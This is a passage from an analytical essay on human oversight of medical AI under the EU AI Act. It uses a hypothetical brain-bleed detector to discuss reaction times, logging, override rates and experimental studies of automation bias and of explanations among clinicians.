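The draft makes the choice part of risk management, with clauses on identifying risk scenarios, on the reaction timeframe and on selecting and documenting measures. The reasoning behind a reaction timeframe fits in one line. A measure can prevent a particular harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

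The scan of the 71-year-old woman whose bleed the detector missed arrived at 02:14, and the radiologist opened it at 04:47. If she needed a diagnosis within an hour, a review the next morning could not have helped her. An alert based on the detector's score would not have gone off, because the detector wrongly gave her scan a low score. But the hospital could set an alert for any emergency head scan that has waited 30 minutes, whatever its score. If the radiologist then took ten minutes to get to the scan and another ten to read it and phone the ward, the ward would know by 03:04, 50 minutes after the scan arrived.

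Other faults leave more or less time, and the same hospital may need all three kinds of measure. The times below are again assumptions.

| Fault | Time until harm | Measure that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a bleed | About an hour | Alert for any emergency head scan that nobody has read after 30 minutes |
| Half the images are missing | About an hour | Alert to a technician as soon as the analysis fails |
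| The detector misses more bleeds after a scanner change | An hour for each patient, but the misses add up over weeks | Weekly review of the flag rate, which protects later patients |
| After a faulty update, the detector flags nearly every scan | Less than an hour on a busy night | Continuous monitoring of the list by someone who may stop the software |

Continuous monitoring adds little when the AI misses a bleed, because a person watching the list would see an unflagged scan among twenty others and have no reason to pick it out. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for effective oversight, describes monitoring as a signal detection task in which the overseer has to notice cues that something is wrong, and those cues must be accessible, observable and timely. Each additional alert also takes up some of the same radiologist's attention, which is probably why the draft standard has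 a clause on overload and conflict.

The Spanish authority AESIA (2025) uses an older distinction between a human in the loop, who approves each action before it takes effect, and a human on the loop, who can reverse an action after the system has taken it. AESIA usually recommends the first arrangement for high-risk systems and discourages the second where harm is hard to undo. The bleed detector combines elements of both, because the radiologist makes every diagnosis but the software reorders the list by itself within seconds. If a person had to approve each reordering, they would have to look at the scan first, which would defeat the purpose of reordering the list.

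CEN's draft has a separate clause on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. An example in AESIA's guide shows why this clause is necessary. In it, a doctor validates each dose from an insulin pump before the patient receives it. This works if the pump proposes a dose occasionally, but it could not work if the pump adjusts the dose every few minutes while the patient sleeps. The provider would then have to rely on automatic limits, such as a maximum dose, and leave people to review the results and change the settings. For the bleed detector, a similar limit could prevent the software from pushing an emergency scan back by more than 20 minutes, whatever score it gives the scan.

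Limits of this kind may protect patients better than a person who oversees the system in name only, but they are hard to reconcile with the duty to make oversight possible during use. A provider that declares intervention infeasible should have to show that a slower design was not reasonable, because otherwise providers could avoid the article by building systems too fast for anyone to intervene.

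### Testing for automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier suggested that testing each oversight arrangement experimentally would be the "gold standard", but they expected standard-setters to have little interest in such a costly requirement. CEN's draft nevertheless has clauses on both testing and awareness, which goes further than they predicted.

AESIA describes one practical method, a "forced error" mode. The provider builds a mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer switches it on before the system goes live and during training. In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. The mode must run only in a test environment, since a deliberate error on a live ward could reach a patient.

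A missed error in such a test is not enough to show automation bias, because radiologists also overlook bleeds without software, so the test needs a comparison group. Suppose ten radiologists each read 20 scans with subtle bleeds without software and overlook the bleed in 16 of the 200 readings, or 8%. Ten comparable radiologists read the same scans with the detector running but every flag suppressed, and overlook the bleed in 36 readings, or 18%. The difference of ten percentage points is an estimate of how much the missing flags misled them.

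The test should also include correct outputs that look wrong, such as a flag on a real bleed in an unusual place. If only caught errors counted, a radiologist who dismissed every output would get full marks. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which develops tests of how well people work with AI, makes the general point that this kind of scoring rewards suspicion.

### Why ordinary logs cannot show that oversight happened

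The log entry for the woman's scan has no field for a person. Even if a log records everything the software did, an inspector may not be able to tell from it whether someone could have intervened before 04:47.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues on logical grounds that a record can be used to answer a yes-or-no question only if some procedure can derive the right answer from its contents. Suppose two nights produce identical logs. On the first, the radiologist is at the screen, with permission to reorder the list. On the second, the only radiologist is covering two hospitals and the account has expired. A person could intervene only on the first night, but any procedure applied to the same log must give the same answer for both. The log therefore cannot show whether a person could intervene, and making it tamper-evident would only prove that nobody had altered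 it.

According to Janssen, the record also needs a classification that connects events to legal categories, and the relation on which the answer to a given question depends. The classification lets a reader tell, for example, that a button press was an override by an authorised overseer. For the question of whether someone could intervene, the record must show who held the authority at that moment and how long they had to use it. The hospital could record who was on duty, what their account allowed, when the scan became visible to them and when the chance to prevent harm ended. The end of that chance is difficult to record because, for a bleed, it is a medical judgement that someone has to make afterwards.

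Janssen presents these additions as necessary but not sufficient, because a complete record may still be false and an authorised person may still be incompetent. A planned experiment will test the criterion with three panels of experts. One panel will receive plain action logs, another will also see how the events derive from one another, and a third will have the legal classification as well. If the panel with plain logs answers the relational questions as well as the third panel does, the criterion is wrong or trivial in that setting. Janssen has not yet reported results.

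*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many failures in work between people and AI come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercises, and that a log of inputs, outputs and errors misses them. The paper proposes six items to record at a minimum. The right-hand column shows what they might mean for the bleed detector.

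| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Transfers of authority | Night radiologist takes over the list at 22:00 |
| Declared and observed role of the system | Declared: sets reading order. Observed: a ward doctor discharged a patient because there was no flag |
| Oversight checkpoints | Radiologist opened the unflagged scan at 04:47 |
| Repair episodes | Radiologist dismissed a flag, and the scan moved down |
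| Grounding signals | Radiologist viewed the same image series that the software analysed |
| Owner of the final decision | Name or code of the radiologist who signed the report |

The second row would be the most valuable in a hospital, because it would reveal a misuse that neither the software nor the radiologist can detect. It is also the hardest to fill in, because the software has no access to the ward doctor's reasons for sending the patient home. The paper illustrates its scheme with an invented hiring process and a Canadian case about an airline's chatbot, so the scheme remains untried on a ward.

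The paper also calls ordinary logs "conformance-insufficient" for high-risk work that people and AI share, which goes further than the text of Article 12 supports. Lawmakers required logs to identify the people who verify a result only for remote biometric identification, and a provider can fairly conclude that they left this out elsewhere on purpose. Janssen makes a more careful legal claim, accepting that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty and relying instead on Article 14. On this view, an organisation that cannot say whether a person was able to intervene has no evidence that effective oversight was possible. AESIA asks for less than either paper, but its recommendation would already improve most logs. It says the system should record both the action it proposed and the action the responsible person finally took.

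#### Cost, surveillance and box-ticking

*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed a logging tool for its AI product and could then trace errors that customers reported. The tool recorded which client organisation had used the product but not which person. Identifying individuals would have required changes to both the login and logging systems, and might have conflicted with data privacy. Hospitals face a further problem because the detector, the reading list and the reports usually come from different suppliers.

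Staff have good reason to be wary of these records. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check decision timestamps for signs of lapsed attention. The same timestamps would let a manager rank radiologists by speed, and a radiologist who knows this may leave scans open longer without examining them more carefully. The hospital can reduce the risk by replacing names with codes and restricting access, and privacy rules for staff records set further limits.

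Requiring more records may also lead people to confirm reviews they haven't properly done. If the software requires a click on "I have reviewed this result" before a scan can be closed, a review will be logged for every scan, including those that nobody looked at properly. A post on a European Commission discussion platform draws this distinction in its title, *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*. A commenter there doubted that many organisations would have employees continuously document their supervision, and expected AI agents to record the context and the opportunities to intervene. Staff would then have less to click, but the hospital would have to check a second AI system.

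A hospital should probably draw as much of its record as it can from actions that staff take anyway, such as opening a scan, moving it or signing a report. It could ask for written reasons only in the few cases where the radiologist and the software disagree.

### What an override rate leaves out

When a log contains both the software's outputs and the radiologist's decisions, the easiest figure to calculate is the override rate, the share of outputs the radiologist rejected. This rate alone doesn't show how well the radiologist is overseeing the software, though managers may read a very low rate as a sign of blind trust and a moderate one as a sign of healthy oversight.

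Suppose a detector produces 1,000 outputs, each either a flag or no flag, and 50 of them are wrong. Two readers each override 40 outputs.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 10 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 30 of 950 | 2 of 950 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Share of errors caught | 20% | 76% |
| Share of correct outputs overturned | 3.2% | 0.2% |
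| Wrong decisions at the end | 70 | 14 |

Reader A let 40 errors through and turned 30 correct outputs into wrong ones, which made 70 wrong decisions, 20 more than there would have been without a reader. Reader B's oversight reduced the number of wrong decisions by 36. A dashboard with only the override rate would show no difference between the two readers.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell right from wrong outputs from the general readiness to intervene. In the formula that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses,

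d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct outputs overturned)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Someone who overrides at random scores 0. Reader A scores about 1.0 and Reader B about 3.6. So Reader A is better than chance, and in fact overrides wrong outputs about six times as often as correct ones. The trouble is that correct outputs are 19 times as common, so even a small rate of mistaken overrides produces many mistakes.

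Whether Reader A does harm overall depends on how much harm each kind of error does. This reader corrects 10 wrong outputs and overturns 30 correct ones, which is worthwhile only if leaving a wrong output in place does more than three times as much harm as overturning a correct one. That may well be true for a missed bleed, so the hospital should count missed bleeds and false flags separately. In the general hospital described earlier, 49 of the 50 wrong outputs were false flags and one was a missed bleed. A radiologist who corrected only the false flags would catch 98% of the errors but miss the only one likely to kill someone.

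None of these figures can be calculated from the software's output and the radiologist's decision alone, because someone also has to establish which outputs were wrong. Treating the radiologist's report as the truth would be circular. All 40 of Reader A's overrides and all 960 accepted outputs would count as correct, so Reader A would appear to have caught every error.

The record therefore needs a later diagnosis that does not depend on the decision under review. It could come from surgery, a follow-up scan, or a second radiologist who sees neither the software's output nor the first report. The entry should state the source and date of the diagnosis, and the input reference should link the diagnosis to the output as the radiologist saw it at the time. Patients who recover at home often have no follow-up scan, so relying on routine follow-up would leave out many apparently healthy cases.

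The hospital can reduce the work by checking a sample. For Reader A, a second radiologist could check all 40 overrides and a random 240 of the 960 accepted outputs, and would expect to find about ten errors among the 240. Allowing for chance, this would put Reader A's share of errors caught between about 12% and 31%, which is a rough estimate but enough to show that something is wrong. A department investigating complaints tends to check only the overrides, which would reveal the 30 mistaken ones but none of the 40 errors that Reader A let through.

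Nobody can calculate the share of errors an overseer caught unless the parties agree on what an error is. In medicine they can use confirmed diagnoses, but in other fields they may disagree. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring program whose provider considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the program invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, and the program fails the provider's test. But EU law does not define discrimination by that threshold, so the employer might still judge the selection fair.

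### Does oversight shift the blame to the overseer?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. As a result, he argues, the policies create a false sense of security and allow vendors and agencies to evade accountability for the harm their algorithms do. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm.

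In a hospital, a radiologist with thirty scans waiting could be blamed as the person who "should have noticed". Official guidance can encourage this. AESIA's guide says, in explaining automation bias, that final responsibility for a prediction or decision is "inherent to the people who interact with the high-risk system", although elsewhere it assigns final responsibility to people at the provider and the organisation using the system. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) observes that clinicians increasingly answer for the outputs of algorithms they cannot verify. It also holds that clinicians fail professionally if they unjustifiably decline a tool with proven benefits. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal category for the point at which others can reasonably expect a doctor to use a validated AI capability.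 Radiologists might then be criticised for ignoring the detector when it was right, as well as for following it when it was wrong.

Laux and Ruschemeier share part of the concern, since a provider that only has to raise awareness of automation bias can warn users and leave the rest to them. But they read the Act as placing responsibility on companies rather than the individual user. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*, so in their view a warning that changes nothing does not satisfy it. Automation bias could itself be evidence that the provider or deployer failed in its duty. The bias would be hard to prove, because a single wrong decision rarely shows it, re-enacting the situation as an experiment costs too much for most lawsuits, and a court would probably depend on psychologists who review the working conditions. Even so, the Act does not remove the radiologist's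 own liability under national law.

People can sometimes catch an algorithm's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in the United States where call workers were shown some miscalculated risk scores. The workers were more likely to override a score when it was badly wrong, because they had other information about the family. They still accepted for investigation 57% of the calls that a faulty score had wrongly marked as mandatory to investigate, though some of those may have warranted investigation anyway. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research overall as mixed.

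That paper also reports a more basic objection. Organisations often introduce AI because it performs better than experts, as in some areas of medical diagnostics, so it is unclear why those experts should correct it. The hotline example suggests that a person needs information the system lacks. A radiologist can get such information by phoning the ward and learning that the patient has become confused. A radiologist who sees only the images the software has already analysed has less to add, although the radiologist and the software may still make different mistakes.

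Whether overseers have a fair chance to intervene depends largely on their employer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* names opportunity, capability and resources as conditions for intervening. TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists operators' ability to do the task among the assumptions behind human oversight, and calls on organisations to provide fair working conditions and enough time for review. Records can help if they cover these conditions as well as the radiologist's clicks. For example, a log entry showing only that a scan was open for 40 seconds looks like evidence of carelessness. If the log also shows that 30 scans were waiting, that one radiologist was on duty and that the detector had raised six false flags in the past hour, the hospital will have to explain its staffing too.

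## Experiments on clinicians who use AI advice

A radiologist with enough time and a working override button may still follow the bleed detector when it is wrong. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act are based on the idea that information about an output makes this mistake less likely. Researchers test this idea by giving clinicians wrong advice, with and without such information, and counting how often they follow it.

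### The usual design

In a typical experiment, clinicians judge cases whose correct diagnosis the researchers know. They judge some cases alone, some with an AI's advice, and some with the advice plus an explanation or confidence score.

Some researchers test every clinician under all the conditions. This requires fewer participants, but clinicians may improve simply because they look at a case a second time. Others randomly assign each clinician to one condition, which avoids this problem but requires larger groups because clinicians differ in skill.

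A good system makes few errors, so a short test of its ordinary outputs would contain hardly any. Researchers therefore often plant wrong advice without telling participants which cases it affects.

As with Readers A and B, the quality of oversight depends on how many wrong outputs clinicians catch and how many correct ones they reject. Many studies report only average accuracy across all cases, which is the simplest result to report, or combine all three measures in a single score.

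### Two studies from 2023

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and laboratory results. The clinicians estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI and six with AI predictions, three of which came from a systematically biased model. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations based on the X-ray image.

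Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the AI changed this, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the explanations reduced the loss by about two points. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations might have slightly increased the loss or prevented more than half of it. Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, in a survey where wrong answers harmed no patients.

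In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the AI was right | Correct grades when the AI was wrong |
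|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. But the two columns cover different mammograms, and Diagnostic Imaging reports that the radiologists never read them without AI, so some of the gap could come from harder images. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review, adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine. A hospital would also be unlikely to keep a system that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

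The effect may not be specific to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Gaube and colleagues labelled human-written advice as coming from either an AI or a person. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under both labels.

Two newer studies more closely resemble the bleed detector case. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested how false flags on brain scans affect readers. Nine readers judged 20 cases with and without AI marks. In the cases with false flags, the inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the marks, but only 7 of 30 with them. The very experienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable both times. With so few readers at each level of experience, one unusually cautious or trusting person could have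 shifted these results considerably.

A missing flag can do more harm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the AI wrongly suggested that images with cancer were clear. The radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and more briefly. If the same happens with brain scans, a radiologist reading an unflagged scan may not look at the thin layer of blood long enough to recognise it.

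### How a higher average can hide worse decisions

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to separate the three outcomes. The study tested CORA, an assistant that answers medical questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and then kept or changed their own answer.

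Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts can be split by whether CORA was right:

| | Decisions | Physician right alone | Physician right with CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

After seeing CORA's advice, the physicians gained 104 correct answers on questions it got right and lost 17 on questions it got wrong. Before seeing the advice, they had correctly answered about half of the questions CORA got wrong, but afterward they caught about a third of its errors. They also rejected about 10% of its correct answers.

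The average hides this loss because it gives each group of cases a weight equal to its size:

average accuracy = share of outputs that are right × accuracy on those cases + share that are wrong × accuracy on those cases

For CORA, this average is 0.875 × 0.90 + 0.125 × 0.34, or about 83%. If a newer model were right 98% of the time and physicians behaved as before, their average would rise to about 88%, although they would still catch only a third of the model's errors. Patients as a whole might well be better off with such a model, but the higher average would not show that anyone was overseeing it effectively.

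Citations made the physicians more willing to follow CORA, whether it was right or wrong. When they were first wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 77% of cases if at least one source seemed to support it, and in 34% if none did. When they were first right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support CORA's answer, compared with 23 of 25 if none did.

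The physicians had good reason to rely on the sources. CORA was right on 93% of the questions for which most raters found a supporting source, and on 66% of the others. In disagreements where either CORA or the physician was right and a source seemed supportive, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times. Following CORA was usually the better choice, but nothing on the screen identified the 23 exceptions, and a source could concern the right disease without establishing the answer.

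The figures on wrong answers come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control how supportive the citations looked. The study also had no group without citations, so some of the 12-point gain could come from participants thinking about each question twice.

### Written explanations compared with plain advice

The result that most supports giving explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and asked each radiologist to diagnose 20 published cases with CT or MRI images. The first group had no AI. The second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the fourth saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

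Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. They were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists' improved ability to judge whether the model was right. This fits the comparison with the list of five, but not the comparison with the plain diagnosis:

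| What radiologists saw | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation, so better error detection is unlikely to explain why they did better than that group. Part of the difference probably came from better advice, since prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%.

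One analysis that adjusted for the model's accuracy still favoured the reasoning. Another, limited to cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, found no significant advantage. The second analysis may be too strict because it excludes the cases in which the format made the largest difference. The groups had only 23 to 30 radiologists each, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

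Spitzer and colleagues suggest an explanation for the result with the list of five: it creates an illusion of completeness and makes doctors less likely to think of a sixth diagnosis. The result is a warning for designers, because a list looks like a safe way to present advice to doctors, who routinely consider several possible diagnoses.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested explanations that use examples. Nine sonographers and one doctor estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, first alone, then with the AI's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation, which showed similar parts of images from the AI's training data. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and 14.3 when the explanation was added, but the second improvement could have been due to chance. The AI alone had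 an average error of 9.4 days.

Some participants did worse with the explanations than without them. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but age, experience and earlier attitudes to AI did not predict who would. The explanations did not change self-reported trust, while participants' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly. With ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate average benefit. The task was also unusual, because sonographers normally measure a fetus instead of judging its age by eye.

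### Confidence signals

A confidence signal could help clinicians more than an explanation if it shows them which outputs are likely to be wrong. After the mammography experiment, Dratsch similarly suggested that a system could show the probability of each output, according to RSNA, the radiologists' society.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of whether physicians who already know about the weaknesses of AI remain vulnerable to automation bias when they can choose whether to use a language model. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which gave one group error-free suggestions and the other group suggestions with planted errors. About 70% of the participants consulted it. The group with flawed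 suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

The course therefore did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Nearly a third of participants didn't consult ChatGPT, so the difference between the groups probably understates the effect of wrong advice on the physicians who read it.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy for automation bias in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests. For each case, this group saw an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light based on the average judgement of three language models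 from different families.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians who saw both the benchmark figure and the traffic light scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw the two together, the trial cannot show which of them helped. The traffic light probably helped because it drew on three other models, which may disagree with a wrong answer that the original model would only repeat in more detail if it explained itself. If all the models make the same mistake, however, the light will turn green beside a wrong recommendation.

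The result may also depend on how many outputs are wrong. Suppose a warning makes clinicians more suspicious of all outputs, so that they reject 60% of wrong ones instead of 40%, but also 10% of correct ones instead of 5%. The table shows the effect on 100 outputs.

| | 50 outputs wrong, as in the trial | 2 outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Additional errors caught | 10 | 0.4 |
| Additional correct outputs rejected | 2.5 | 4.9 |

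The same warning would look excellent in an experiment but could do more harm than good on a ward. A signal that responds to individual cases should do better, because it does not warn against most correct outputs. To find out whether the traffic light does better, the researchers would need to report results separately for the three correct and the three incorrect recommendations.

It is unclear whether a plain confidence score works better than an explanation. Spitzer and colleagues found a gain of 7.2 points for step-by-step reasoning over a plain diagnosis, and in the traffic-light trial the combined signals had a gain of 7.6 points over a plain recommendation. The figures come from different tasks, models and scoring systems, and their wide intervals overlap almost completely. A fair test would use the same group of clinicians, the same cases and the same AI errors for both methods,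 and include a comparison group that sees neither a score nor an explanation.

### Making clinicians commit to a judgement first

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for measures that make people think before they accept advice. The most common version hides the AI's output until the clinician has recorded a judgement. With the bleed detector, the radiologist would have to enter "bleed" or "no bleed" before seeing the flag, which should keep the flag from influencing their first look at the scan.

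In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with an AI that gradually failed. They asked 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer first, and half gave their own answer before seeing it. All had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

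The participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. Those who had to answer on their own first still recognised the sounds as well as before, but many then changed a correct answer to match the AI. Their confidence in themselves fell faster than their trust in the system.

Every AI answer in the last set was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy there equals the share of errors caught. Participants who saw the AI's answer first caught 65% of the errors. Those who had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's caught 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Only six of the 48 participants said afterwards that they had noticed the system getting worse, rising to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes.

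The experiment is evidence against treating an initial judgement as a sufficient safeguard, but the difference in the last set does not prove that judging first does harm. The researchers had expected the opposite, the groups were small, and the sounds in that set no longer matched the pictures on the screen, which could have confused people. It is also unrealistic for an AI to be always wrong for long, since reversing its answers would make it perfect.

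Correct AI advice may also help less when it comes late. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic support in which early suggestions improved accuracy, but those made after doctors had formed a hypothesis had little effect. A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis over conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

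More demanding forms of friction may work better. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found two experiments in which explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong outputs. One slowed clinicians down, and the other presented contrasting explanations, like the arguments of opposing lawyers. A radiologist could use such a tool for a few doubtful scans each night, but hardly for every scan.

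### When clinicians reject correct advice

Several recent studies found that clinicians often ignored AI advice that could have helped them, a problem that gets less attention than over-reliance. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) measured this among dermatologists. They took the AI's advice in only 139 of the 1,384 decisions where they were initially wrong and the AI was right. When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 decisions.

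They therefore missed 1,245 chances to correct a mistake, while wrong advice misled them 82 times, so a warning about automation bias would have been the wrong remedy. These results contrast with CORA's. Chanda and colleagues also tested physicians in dermatology, who accepted correct advice in 64% of comparable cases. The systems, tasks and ways of presenting advice all differed, so a hospital cannot assume its own clinicians will resemble either group.

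*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) found a similar problem in examinations for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. The examiners disregarded correct AI indications in almost 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were especially reluctant to follow the AI, and they remained more confident than the others whether or not the AI was right.

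AI advice can also introduce as many errors as it corrects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, which corrected 29 errors and created 38 new ones. Harmful changes were no more frequent under time pressure, but the estimates they produced were further from the correct value. The researchers had to discard some data and could not formally test these results.

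Experience explains part of the variation. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) notes that junior readers gain most from correct alerts and lose most from incorrect ones. In the study's own results, however, emergency specialists also improved greatly on subtle cases of collapsed lung. Showing explanations only to trainees would leave these specialists without help on some cases where they need it.

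### From test cases to clinical work

Most of these experiments took each clinician an hour or less and used cases with a known answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised research on language models has used fixed written cases or structured tasks. In a real consultation, the doctor is still gathering information when the advice arrives. A doctor who doubts the advice can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, none of which a written case allows. However, the doctor may have little time for this if other patients are waiting.

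Older trials show that access to a strong language model may achieve little by itself. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those with conventional resources 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. Later trials have been more favourable. *AI Consilium* reports that, in recent meta-analyses, clinicians with language models do better on average on several diagnostic measures. The gains vary greatly, and the analysts found substantial risks of bias, including a tendency for favourable results to reach publication. Average gains also do not measure how many wrong outputs clinicians caught.

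Evidence from live care is scarce and harder to interpret. Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial in an emergency department where 45 physicians received AI predictions with heat maps during their normal work. The model was highly accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial in routine care. To check whether doctors had simply copied the chatbot's assessments, the researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish the assisted group's clinical notes from the unassisted group's. It did little better than chance, which they regard as compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. The result is reassuring about wholesale copying, but it cannot show how doctors would react to a wrong assessment, because a doctor who accepts one serious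 error in a hundred cases would still produce notes that look normal overall.

Artificially high error rates could distort the results in either direction. Participants who see several wrong answers within half an hour may become suspicious, which would make results better in experiments than in practice, but Schlicker and colleagues' participants mostly failed to notice a much steeper decline. When errors are rare, a radiologist may go weeks without seeing one and gradually stop checking.

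Short experiments also cannot show long-term effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's first interactions with a system strongly shape how they use it later. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw errors, even though the system was performing as expected. An experiment that lasts one afternoon cannot show which of these effects is stronger after six months, or whether clinicians lose skill through long use.

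Many of the models tested are also out of date. A current model would make fewer mistakes on the same cases, so the accuracy gains from GPT-4 are a poor guide to what clinicians could achieve today. The findings on human behaviour will probably stay relevant for longer, because they concern what people do when a persuasive source disagrees with them. Clinicians may find newer models' remaining errors harder to catch if those errors are subtler and better argued.

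### Do explanations help, or do they mainly raise trust?

Ud Din and colleagues' review of 51 studies of explanations in medical imaging includes evidence for both views. The table counts only studies that measured an outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive effect | Negative effect | Mixed or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 1 | 8 |
| Quality of decisions | 34 | 23 | 1 | 10 |
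| Resistance to wrong outputs | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

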